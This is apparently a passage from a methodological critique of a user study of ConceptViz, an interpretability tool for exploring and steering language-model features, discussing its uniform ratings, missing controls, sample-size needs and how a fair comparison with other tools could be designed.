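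The average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Of the 120 answers, four were neutral and the rest agreed or strongly agreed. The students clearly liked ConceptViz, but the ratings are too uniform to show much about which parts of it work. The highest-rated of the six views averaged 4.58 and the lowest 4.42, a difference of only two points when the scores from all 12 people are added up.

The view for steering a feature was among the highest rated, and the students agreed that it let them observe the feature's causal effect on the output. Their agreement shows only what they believed they had observed. One student said it sometimes took several attempts to find anything meaningful. The study didn't include an unrelated feature as a control, so we can't tell whether the students would have found its effects just as convincing.

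In the task on negative emotions, all 12 students had the same question and had to choose one feature, so Li and colleagues could easily have reported how many chose the same one and how long they took. Agreement by itself would not show that the choice was right, because the students could have followed the same recommendations from ConceptViz even if the feature's description was wrong. To check accuracy, the researchers could have tested each chosen feature on new passages that people had already labeled for emotion.

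A proper comparison would need many participants. Suppose researchers find the right feature 50% of the time with their usual tools and 80% of the time with a new display. With one task per person, a study would need nearly 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and few laboratories can recruit 80 interpretability researchers. Giving each person several tasks with each tool would reduce the number of people needed. Students with some training could also take part, as they did in the ConceptViz study, although their results might not carry over to experts.

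The usual tools would have to give access to the same data, because otherwise an advantage for ConceptViz might come from its precomputed descriptions rather than its display. To test a single principle, the two conditions must be even more alike. In a test of linked views, both groups could use all six ConceptViz views, but for one group a click would not update the other views, so people would have to enter the feature's number in each one. North and Shneiderman's experiment with census data used a similar design. For language models, the tasks should include some features with misleading descriptions, to test whether the links help people notice errors as well as save time.
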